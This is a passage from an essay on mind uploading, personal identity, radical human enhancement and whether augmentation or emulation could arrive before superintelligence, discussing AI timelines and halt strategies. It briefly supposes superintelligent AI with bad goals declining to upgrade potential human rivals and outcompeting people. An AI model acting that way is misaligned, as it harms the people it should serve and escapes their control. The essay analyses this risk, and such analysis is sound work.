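The hardest case is a copy made while the original is still alive. Schneider illustrates it with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumor, pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. He expects to wake up cured. After the scan, the android remembers being Jake, but the man in the scanner still has the tumor.

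Chalmers uses a case like this to argue against destructive scanning. If Dave's brain survives the scan, the copy is not Dave, and destroying his brain can't turn the copy into Dave. So if the scan destroys his brain, Dave dies and a digital twin takes his place. Schneider reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time, which the man in the scanner does and the android does not. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading could preserve a person only if a mind were an abstract object, and that a person could then have many instances, just as a book can have many copies.

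Defenders of the psychological view can answer that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. The copy would then be Dave only if his original brain no longer existed. But this makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. The same problem arises if a company destroys an engineer's brain while scanning it and then runs copies of her. On the usual version of the psychological view, she survives if the company runs one copy but not if it runs a hundred, because a hundred different people can't all be her. Weir quotes Parfit's objection: "how can a double success be a failure?"

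Parfit's solution is to stop asking which copy is the engineer, since each one preserves nearly everything she had reason to care about. *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's post on the economics of digital minds, says that when an employer runs a copy for an hour and then deletes it, this is in a sense killing a person. On Parfit's view, it is closer to losing an hour's memories, as long as other copies carry on.

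Weir thinks Parfit's view is a trap for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. They hope to escape death by uploading, and they think it will work because they believe a person is just a pattern. But if Parfit is right, people who are just patterns have much less reason to care about their own survival. Weir considers the philosopher Ernest Sosa's reply that if identity turns out to be psychological continuity, we should value that continuity as much as we valued identity. Weir compares this with valuing amethyst because you think it magically prevents drunkenness. If you learn that it is only violet quartz, you may reasonably value it less. That is fair, but people may also go on loving an ordinary stone, and Weir does not show that anyone who still cares about psychological continuity is mistaken.

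Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 of them in which 34% favored a psychological view and 17% a biological one. In the same survey, 38% thought people would survive a teleporter that destroyed them and built a duplicate from new matter, while 31% thought they would die. A 2020 survey asked about uploading, which the 2009 survey had not, and a little over half of the philosophers called it death and about a quarter called it survival.

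### One percent a month

Chalmers thinks the best case for surviving an upload is gradual replacement. Suppose that a silicon circuit takes over the work of 1% of Dave's brain each month, and call the result after *n* months Dave*ₙ*. His argument is:

1. For every *n* below 100, Dave*ₙ*₊₁ is the same person as Dave*ₙ*.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. Therefore Dave survives with no biological brain at all.

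Anyone who denies the first step has to say which replacement kills Dave. If replacing 1% of the brain at a time seems too much, Chalmers can replace one neuron at a time. People lose neurons all their lives, and nobody thinks that losing one kills them. Chalmers then speeds up the process from years to hours to seconds. The limiting case is replacing the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading. If Dave survives the slow version, it is hard to say at what speed the process would kill him.

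Weir objects that surviving the first replacement doesn't guarantee surviving the hundredth. A person could probably survive having 1% of their brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not 100%. Chalmers would answer that silicon circuits, unlike Lego bricks, perform the same function as the neurons they replace. According to Weir, this assumes what Chalmers needs to prove, which is that a person survives as long as something performs the same function.

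Chalmers also points out that Dave's friends would believe he had survived, and that the stream of consciousness would be unbroken. Weir repeats Joseph Corabi and Schneider's replies that a perfect impostor would convince Dave's friends just as well, and that an unbroken stream might begin as Dave's and end as somebody else's.

A person's survival could also be a matter of degree. Dave might survive less and less as the months go by, just as a heap of sand gradually stops being a heap as grains are removed, with no single grain making the difference. Chalmers allows this but notes that the brain's ordinary replacement of its own matter would then be gradually killing all of us. This comparison is his strongest argument, and it makes gradual replacement much safer than scanning on any view except the bodily one. But gradual replacement is also the form of uploading furthest from existing technology,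 because nobody has a device that can learn what a neuron does and take its place.

### What would be worth keeping

A faithful emulation would keep all of a person's human limits, so someone who wanted to equal a superintelligence in quality would have to change much more than their substrate. The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks they should not do this. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truly Human Enhancement*, he accepts moderate enhancement, which takes people to or near the limits of what is now humanly possible, but rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond those limits. His examples of radical enhancement include running a marathon in fifteen minutes and thinking a thousand times faster and more creatively. By this definition, matching a superintelligence would require radical enhancement.

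Agar compares the result with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping people. The victims keep all their memories but lose love and ambition, and they urge everyone else to join them, saying life is much better now. On a simple psychological view, they might count as survivors, but Agar thinks they have lost what made their lives worth having.

Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, gives a milder example. People love Jane Austen's novels for their insight into human beings, and a mind far beyond ours might find them trivial. Agar sees nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee, but given what he values, becoming either would be a bad choice for him. John Danaher, in a series of articles published by IEET, stresses that Agar claims only that radical enhancement could undermine a person's identity,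 and that avoiding the risk would be wise.

Bostrom (2008) argues in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for us. The title suggests a reply to Agar. As people grow up, they lose their love of toys, most of their early memories and many of their friends. A four-year-old could hardly imagine enjoying a marriage or a career in law, yet very few adults wish they had stayed four. Bostrom also considers the worry that posthuman life would conflict with people's commitments and ways of life. As Shores (2009) summarizes the objection, it would not be good for a clover to become a rhododendron. But people, unlike clovers, can want to become something else, and they regularly change their own ways of life.

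Agar accepts that children should give weight to what their adult selves will want, because most children want and expect to grow up. An adult who has no plans to become posthuman has no such reason to defer to a posthuman self who would find their marriage worthless. This is a good defense of people who want to stay as they are, but it does much less to show that someone who longs to understand what a superintelligence understands would be wrong to change. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls most of Agar's psychology speculative and adds that minds bored by our problems could presumably find harder ones. Agar himself allows radical enhancement when the alternative is worse, just as it makes sense to jump from a moving car heading for a cliff. Many people who want to merge with AI think the alternative for humanity is worse.

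### The more a mind changes

For a human to match a superintelligence, the resulting mind must be as capable as the machine, and it must still be the same person and recognizably human. The more someone alters a mind to reach that capability, the weaker the claim that a human has matched the machine. For example, a mind that could hold far more than seven items in working memory would be less like a human one.

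Speed is an exception. An emulation sped up a thousand times would keep its memories, sense of humour and loyalties, so a person could in principle come much closer to a machine's pace without becoming a different kind of mind. Using a computer doesn't raise the problem in the same way, though the computer may then do most of the thinking. The dilemma is most serious for quality superintelligence, where a person could match the machine only by thinking in a new way.

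Chalmers suggests that a person could survive even a complete redesign if the changes came one component at a time and each new mind was reasonably continuous with the last. An invented example shows what that could involve. Suppose that each step lets a mind hold 1% more items in working memory, and also changes a random 1% of the features it still shares with the original person:

items held in mind after *n* steps = 7 × 1.01*ⁿ*

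share of the original left after *n* steps = 0.99*ⁿ*

After 100 steps the mind holds about 19 items and keeps 37% of the original. After 694 steps it holds about 7,000 items and keeps less than 0.1%. Although each step changes the mind only slightly, the last mind has almost nothing in common with the first. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines someone adding one brain chip after another and asks, "At what point will you even be you?" The psychological view gives no exact point. On Parfit's view there may not be one, but the person at the start has less and less reason to care about the later minds.

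The example assumes that every improvement removes a random piece of the original. Engineers might instead protect a person's memories and affections while enlarging everything else, which would stop the decline. Nobody knows whether those parts of a mind can be separated from the rest. For example, a person who could predict everything their friends were about to say might remember loving them and still find that the friendships had changed.

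A series of changes can produce someone the original person would have rejected, even if each mind freely approves the next change. Requiring that approval may still help, since it would rule out the Body Snatchers, whose victims approved only afterwards. But suppose a woman agrees to become slightly less sentimental so that she can concentrate better. Her new self, who misses sentiment a little less, agrees to the same change again. After fifty rounds she no longer visits her children, which would have horrified the woman who made the first choice. Agar makes a similar point about dementia, which people have reason to prevent even when it comes on slowly.

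If the woman were an emulation, engineers could test the result by keeping a paused copy of her from before the first step. After the fiftieth, they could wake the copy and ask what it thought of the later mind. If it recognized that mind as what it had hoped to become, there would be a good case that she had grown. But the copy might be unable to understand a mind that could match a superintelligence. It could check whether the later mind still kept its promises and cared about the same people, but it would have to take much of the rest on trust.

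Ordinary growth passes this test only in part. A woman who learns calculus at eighteen shares few memories with the child she was at four, yet we still consider her the same person, so a person can survive a great deal of change. But both the child and the student are human, with roughly the same kind of brain. The analogy is therefore much stronger support for the claim that an individual could survive becoming posthuman than for the claim that a human being would then match the machine.

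Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes taking the small steps over many generations. Each generation would receive a moderate enhancement, partly before birth or in infancy, and could vote to stop. Nobody would have to live through a radical change, so nobody would lose the values they grew up with. Brennan admits that people at the end might be unable to relate to their unenhanced ancestors, but accepts this for the sake of progress. On this plan, anyone who matched a superintelligence would be a distant descendant of ours, which isn't what most people mean when they say that "we" will keep up.

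### Competition for the least human mind

People who changed themselves freely could stop when they had gained enough. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers what might happen if competition kept them from stopping.

In Bostrom's first scenario, uploads can buy mental skills from one another. An upload that needs to do its accounts rents an arithmetic module instead of using its own knowledge. Later it hires a language module to express its thoughts and an executive module to run its life. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so the market favors them over the odd parts of individual minds. Some uploads still do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and lose ground. The result may be what Bostrom calls an uninhabited society, a rich and brilliant economy with no conscious beings in it, much as a corporation today has no experiences beyond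 those of its employees.

In his second scenario, the workers remain conscious but have no use for humor, friendship, art or play. They do repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. People enjoy games and music because their ancestors evolved those tastes, but the same tastes may not help minds that reproduce by copying. Such a population could double within days, so even a small advantage in productivity would spread quickly.

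*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), a post on Kaj Sotala's blog, treats people's inability to become mindless outsourcers as one of the limits that technology could remove. An accountant can use a calculator but can't sell the part of her brain that does arithmetic, so anyone who wants her judgment has to employ her whole mind, including the parts that would rather not be working. Uploading would remove that protection by making it possible to separate those parts.

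Bostrom considers whether play and art might survive because they show off hidden qualities, as a peacock's tail does. He is doubtful, since uploads would not need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly instead of judging it by its play or art. He acknowledges that the most efficient minds might turn out to be roughly human, if a mathematics module only worked well with the language module it had developed alongside. He argues only that we can't count on progress to preserve what we value, not that either scenario will happen. That seems right. The scenarios depend on technology that may never exist, but the pressure behind them is familiar from chess teams, where programs displaced their human partners by getting better, without anyone needing to be hostile to the humans.

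Losing such a competition would not necessarily mean extinction. Suppose two groups of uploads start equally rich. One keeps its human interests and increases its wealth by 10% a year, while the other gives them up and manages 12%. After a century the first group is almost 14,000 times as rich as it was, but its share of the total has fallen from a half to about 14%. Its members might live wonderfully, though they would have less and less say in what happened. Bostrom questions whether they could resist the other group forever.

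He thinks the only remedy may be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could limit copying and stop minds from gaining an advantage by giving up the traits that make them worth being. The limits would have to apply to AI systems as well as uploads. Otherwise, people who kept their human traits would still have to compete with AI systems that lack them.

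## Could augmentation or uploading arrive in time to matter?

A world order that limited AI could also give people time to improve themselves. Without such limits, if a superintelligence arrived in 2035, a way of making people smarter that was ready in 2070 would come too late to help them deal with it.

### The cyborg horse

Yudkowsky and Soares expect augmentation to come too late. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares it to building a cyborg horse that can race a Model T. Anyone who could make good enough motors and controls for the horse could presumably build a fast car sooner, because a car doesn't have to be connected to a living animal.

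The analogy fits implants well, because AI developers could apply a good theory of how brains represent thoughts without having to operate on anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even if a person could control ten computers by thought, an AI could control a million, ten thousand times faster.

Genetic enhancement could improve a great deal without helping AI developers, because a clinic can select an embryo by its polygenic score without knowing how brains think. But each attempt takes a long time. If developers release a better AI every four months, they get sixty attempts in the twenty years it takes to raise one enhanced child.

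Augmentation would come first only if AI took decades longer than many of its developers expect, or if somebody found a large improvement that works on adults. In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on the dangers of making people smarter, one participant suggests that brain implants or signaling molecules could in theory work much faster than genetic methods. Nobody has shown that either would produce a large gain. Someone who helped write a proposal for editing genes in adult brains now considers it far too optimistic without breakthroughs in both editing and delivery.

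The analogy also leaves out politics, because people can decide whether and when to build a superintelligence, whereas horses had no say in whether Ford built cars.

### Forecasts two decades apart

Some of the earliest dates for advanced AI come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians had been late 2029 and early 2032.

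In the summer, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier and published a simpler way to calculate them. It starts from how much AI speeds up programming at AI companies, and assumes that the gain over unaided speed keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup:

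5 months × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = about 21 months

That points to the spring of 2028. But the estimate of current speed relies partly on surveys of AI company employees, who may overrate their tools. A study by the testing organization METR found a speedup of only 4 to 20%, although METR thought its figures were too low. Starting from 4%, the same calculation gives about 44 months, or the spring of 2030.

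An automated coder is not yet a superintelligence. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not intervene. The group's summer forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without delays caused by governments.

The slow forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which surveyed a panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it arrives by 2100, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a 40%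 chance of AGI by 2050, but this is approximate because different people may have supplied the two medians.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians in early 2026 | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Superintelligence in *AI 2040* without government action | 2030 |
| Superintelligence in the plan that *AI 2040* recommends | 2040 |
| AGI, medians of superforecasters and experts, if before 2100 | 2047 and 2050 |
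| A child from an embryo selected in 2027 turns 20 | 2047 |
| A child born from lab-made eggs in 2035 turns 25 | 2060 |

The groups are partly forecasting different things. Writing software is a much smaller task than outperforming good professionals in every office job, and the panel's dates allow for regulation, war or anything else that might slow AI down. Recent progress in programming and mathematics supports the earlier dates for those fields, but it is weaker evidence about jobs where AI companies have little data and can't easily check the results.

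Under the fast forecast, an embryo selected in 2027 would be a toddler when superintelligence arrived. Even under the slower plan in *AI 2040*, the child would be about 12. Under the slow forecast, the child would reach adulthood around the time of AGI, but with an advantage of only a few IQ points. Larger genetic gains require methods that don't yet exist, and any children born using them would still need time to grow up.

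### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029. He thinks that in the 2030s tiny devices will travel through the bloodstream to the brain and connect it to computers. This would begin a merger of humans and computers that he expects to be complete by 2045.

Kurzweil has made enough predictions for people to check his record. In 1990, he said a computer would beat the world chess champion by about 1998, and one did so in 1997. But in 1999, he wrongly predicted that by 2009 people would produce most text by dictating it to computers. Kurzweil judged that 86% of his predictions for 2009 were right or essentially right. Volunteers organized by the researcher Stuart Armstrong accepted fewer than half of them as correct, and only about a quarter of his predictions for 2019.

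His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looked very early when he made it in 1999, but it is now close to some expert forecasts. His forecast for merging has much less support, because nobody has built a device that could travel through the bloodstream and connect a human brain to a computer. Even if he is right about both, human-level AI will have existed for 16 years by the time the billionfold increase in intelligence he predicts is complete. AI could surpass people long before that unless it stopped improving or people merged with it quickly enough at each stage.

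### Why emulation would probably follow AI

The 2026 estimate of an emulation's running costs also covers how long one would take to build. If human-level AI arrived tomorrow and people used it to build an emulation, the author thinks they would need at least about a year. Six months might be possible if everything worked the first time and somebody spent around $10 billion on equipment. The one-year figure is one person's rough judgment, but the reasons for it are easy to check.

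A very capable AI could trace neurons and correct mistakes in the wiring map almost immediately, but it couldn't make living cells grow that fast. To learn how neurons change with experience, researchers might grow them in a dish, stimulate them and then measure their molecules. The neurons take one to three months to mature. Measuring them destroys them, so researchers need a new set for each time point they study.

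The researchers would then have to test the whole process on at least one mouse, and they might want to test it on a monkey too. Scanning a human brain destroys it, so if they discovered afterward that they had failed to record an important molecule, they couldn't scan the brain again.

One scenario for scanning a human brain involves cutting it into about 1.2 million one-millimeter cubes, each of which needs four or five days of treatment and imaging. Finishing in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and finishing in a month would take about 192,000. Factories currently make only a few hundred suitable research microscopes a year. Chemical preparation would take several weeks regardless of the number of microscopes.

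Even the finished copy would take time to test. Checking whether it stayed sane for a year of its own life would take about ten weeks if it ran at five times human speed. The author warns that small errors in the rules for learning could leave an uploaded person "effectively drunk or insane".

A superintelligence might invent a better method. The author doubts it, because the information is spread through the whole brain in details about 15 nanometers across, and no known signal could carry that much information out of living tissue without damaging it. That is a good argument against any method we can describe, but it is hard for people to know what a superintelligence could never think of.

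By one estimate, spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI arrives would bring the first emulation forward by only three to nine days, because a capable AI would soon redo most of the work. Spending hundreds of billions could make emulation arrive first, but according to the same analysis, nobody is likely to spend that much in time.

### Stop AI, then make people smarter

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose halting the development of advanced AI and using the time to produce augmented people who can solve the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI whose goals are good for humanity. They think these people would need years or decades to work on it and could not win a six-year race against AI companies.

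This strategy doesn't require people to equal a superintelligence. If AI development stops, researchers only have to become good enough to solve one problem, however hard, instead of keeping up with AI that improves every few months. Yudkowsky and Soares think people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might manage it. These people would have roughly ordinary human brains and emotions, so they would probably avoid most of the threat to identity of a radical redesign.

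Above all, Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers who can tell when an idea will fail and who rarely expect a plan to work unless it will. Alchemists were confident they could turn lead into gold, and humanity survived their mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistake about superintelligence would kill everyone.

Embryo tests use polygenic scores that predict IQ and years of schooling. Recognizing one's own errors is a different ability, and nobody has a polygenic score that predicts it. Very intelligent people may be better at spotting bad arguments, but also at inventing arguments for what they already believe. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan depends on the first effect being much larger, and they support this with examples of genius rather than measurements.

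Whether augmentation arrives in time also depends on governments, which would have to stop AI development everywhere, including in countries that distrust each other, and keep it stopped while the enhanced children grew up and worked. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* that researchers would probably find ways to build powerful AI with less computing, and that somebody might eventually evade the ban. They see augmentation as the way to end the halt safely before it fails.

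*New cause area*, an appeal for work on human intelligence amplification, argues that having a way out in 40 years instead of 50 might reduce the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point. A simple calculation shows when that is plausible. If a halt has the same chance *p* of failing each year, the chance that it lasts 40 years but not 50 is

(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

Cutting the time augmentation needs from 50 years to 40 would raise the chance that the halt lasts long enough by about one percentage point if the halt has a 10% chance of failing each year, and by about eight points if it has a 2% chance. Reducing the annual chance of failure from 10% to 2% would raise the chance of the halt lasting 50 years from 0.5% to 36%. Someone who wants augmentation to arrive in time should therefore care even more about making the halt reliable than about speeding up the biology.

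Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a program to create brilliant researchers might produce people who seize power. They suggest choosing people who are visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly and putting them in well-designed institutions. Choosing is harder with embryos, since nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic. The children might also grow up not wanting to work on AI, and a decent society would have to let them do something else.

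### Let AI upgrade people

Another strategy is to build advanced AI first and use it to improve human biology, design implants or create emulations. Kurzweil's predictions imply something like this, since he expects human-level AI well before humans fully merge with AI.

Using AI to develop the upgrades needs less international cooperation than a long halt to AI development, but the AI has to share people's goals, or at least obey people, before any enhanced humans exist to help check it. The people who control the AI also have to let everyone else use what it discovers. If they kept the upgrades for themselves, most people could end up far behind both them and the AI.

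If the AI's goals were good, there would be no hurry, since it could protect people for fifty years while they decided whether they wanted to change. Anyone who then matched it would do so out of curiosity or pride, and with the AI's help. If its goals were bad, it would have little reason to upgrade people who might become rivals. Under this strategy, augmentation therefore can't make the first superintelligence safe.

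AI systems short of superintelligence could speed up research. Yudkowsky and Soares think carefully targeted biotechnology AI might help. Such a system could look for better ways to edit genes without having goals in the wider world. It might shorten the search for a safe method from twenty years to five, but a child with edited genes would still take two decades to grow up.

*AI 2040* combines AI development with a slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox summarize it as a verified agreement between the United States and China to prevent runaway self-improvement, followed by a decade of cautious alignment work. *AI 2040* assumes that the two governments can check on each other and that unenhanced researchers, helped by AI, can make superintelligence safe by 2040. People enhanced before birth would be too young to help by then. If the unenhanced researchers failed, a longer halt would be needed for enhanced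 people to grow up and try.

### Work on both

Some advocates of human enhancement would develop it while AI development continues. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* describes its title as a very common objection to enhancing people by changing or selecting the genes they are born with. The best answer is that nobody knows when AGI will arrive. The experts' median forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey give roughly a 60% chance that it comes after 2050 or not at all this century. Even Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, whose forecast is on the fast side, gives a 20% chance that there will be no automated coder by 2035.

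Enhancement research would help mainly if AI develops slowly, which is likely enough to plan for. Yudkowsky and Soares reject enhancement as a way to solve alignment while AI development continues, because the enhanced researchers would have to work under the pressure of an arms race. Pursuing enhancement alongside AI development is therefore a reasonable way to prepare for slow AI development, but a poor substitute for a halt if development is fast and AI's goals are likely to be dangerous.

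### Would smarter people build safer AI?

Making people smarter could also increase the danger, because some of them would go to work for AI companies. Benson-Tilsen argues for enhancement in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification, and X-risk is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe). His *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives reasons enhancement might make things worse.

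He begins by arguing that making people less intelligent surely wouldn't reduce the danger, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest. He concludes that raising intelligence probably helps. His first premise is the weak point. If everyone had been a little less able at mathematics, AI might have arrived a century later or never, and people might have been no worse at agreeing not to build it.

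His argument about ideas is better. He thinks a destructive AI is easier to build than a beneficial one, just as cutting a patient open takes much less understanding than operating successfully. Developers can also learn from AI systems that merely fail to work, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave nobody to learn from the mistake. If so, extra intelligence should help safety more than it helps development. Developers can currently make progress by buying more chips, but nobody knows how to solve alignment that way, which gives this conclusion some support.

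Benson-Tilsen also expects enhanced people to cure diseases and create wealth, which would weaken the public case for taking risks with AI. He thinks smarter AI researchers would be more likely to see the danger, or would at least find it harder to dismiss warnings from people clearly more able than themselves. The claim about warnings seems more plausible, since AI companies already employ many of the cleverest people in the world, who know the arguments about extinction and have gone on working. Benson-Tilsen concedes that very clever people can still deceive themselves.

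The effects of enhancement also depend on how many people get it. If only a few do, they might escape everyone else's control. If it is widely available, Benson-Tilsen thinks the majority will become better at restraining those who take dangerous risks. Widespread use would require prices far below those of embryo screening today, and enough public trust.

His case is reasonable if alignment research mainly needs good ideas and society has time to use them, but weak if enhanced people would mostly join an AI race already under way. Whether enhancement makes AI safer may therefore depend on whether governments have halted AI development before the enhanced children choose careers.

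### The danger in half an emulation

A complete emulation of a kind and sensible person would have human values from the start, and might help make AI safe. But researchers would understand parts of the brain long before they could copy a whole one. Critics who would welcome a complete emulation fear that AI companies would use partial discoveries, such as a better learning rule, to build more powerful systems with none of a person's values. They think solving anywhere from 5 to 95% of the problem would make the world more dangerous.

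Filling gaps with machine learning makes this worse. If researchers don't know how a real neuron learns, they can train an artificial part that learns well enough to keep the system working. The result might behave like the original person for thirty seconds, then gradually diverge, because training a system to be useful is easier than training it to be human in the way one particular person is. Money is also available for such discoveries. Flourish, a company with reported funding of $500 million, wants to collect brain data partly to find what one of its neuroscientists calls the brain's "core algorithm".

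So far, little has passed from neuroscience to AI in this way. According to the source of the running-cost estimate, $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The critics reply that neuroscience has contributed little because it has not advanced far, and that a project close to success would be much more dangerous. These positions are compatible. Cheap research today probably does little harm and little to bring emulation closer, while a project large enough to succeed soon would need much better secrecy than scientists are used to.

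Mapping a brain's wiring looks safer than other emulation research. A wiring map records what one brain is like without explaining how brains learn, so it should be less useful to AI companies than a working learning rule. But an emulation that can't learn would be of little use for making AI safe, so emulation most needs research on how brains learn, which is the research critics most want to avoid.

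A halt on AI would reduce the danger from these discoveries, but it could also hinder uploading. Governments would probably enforce the halt by restricting large collections of AI chips, and a single detailed emulation might need 20,000 chips.
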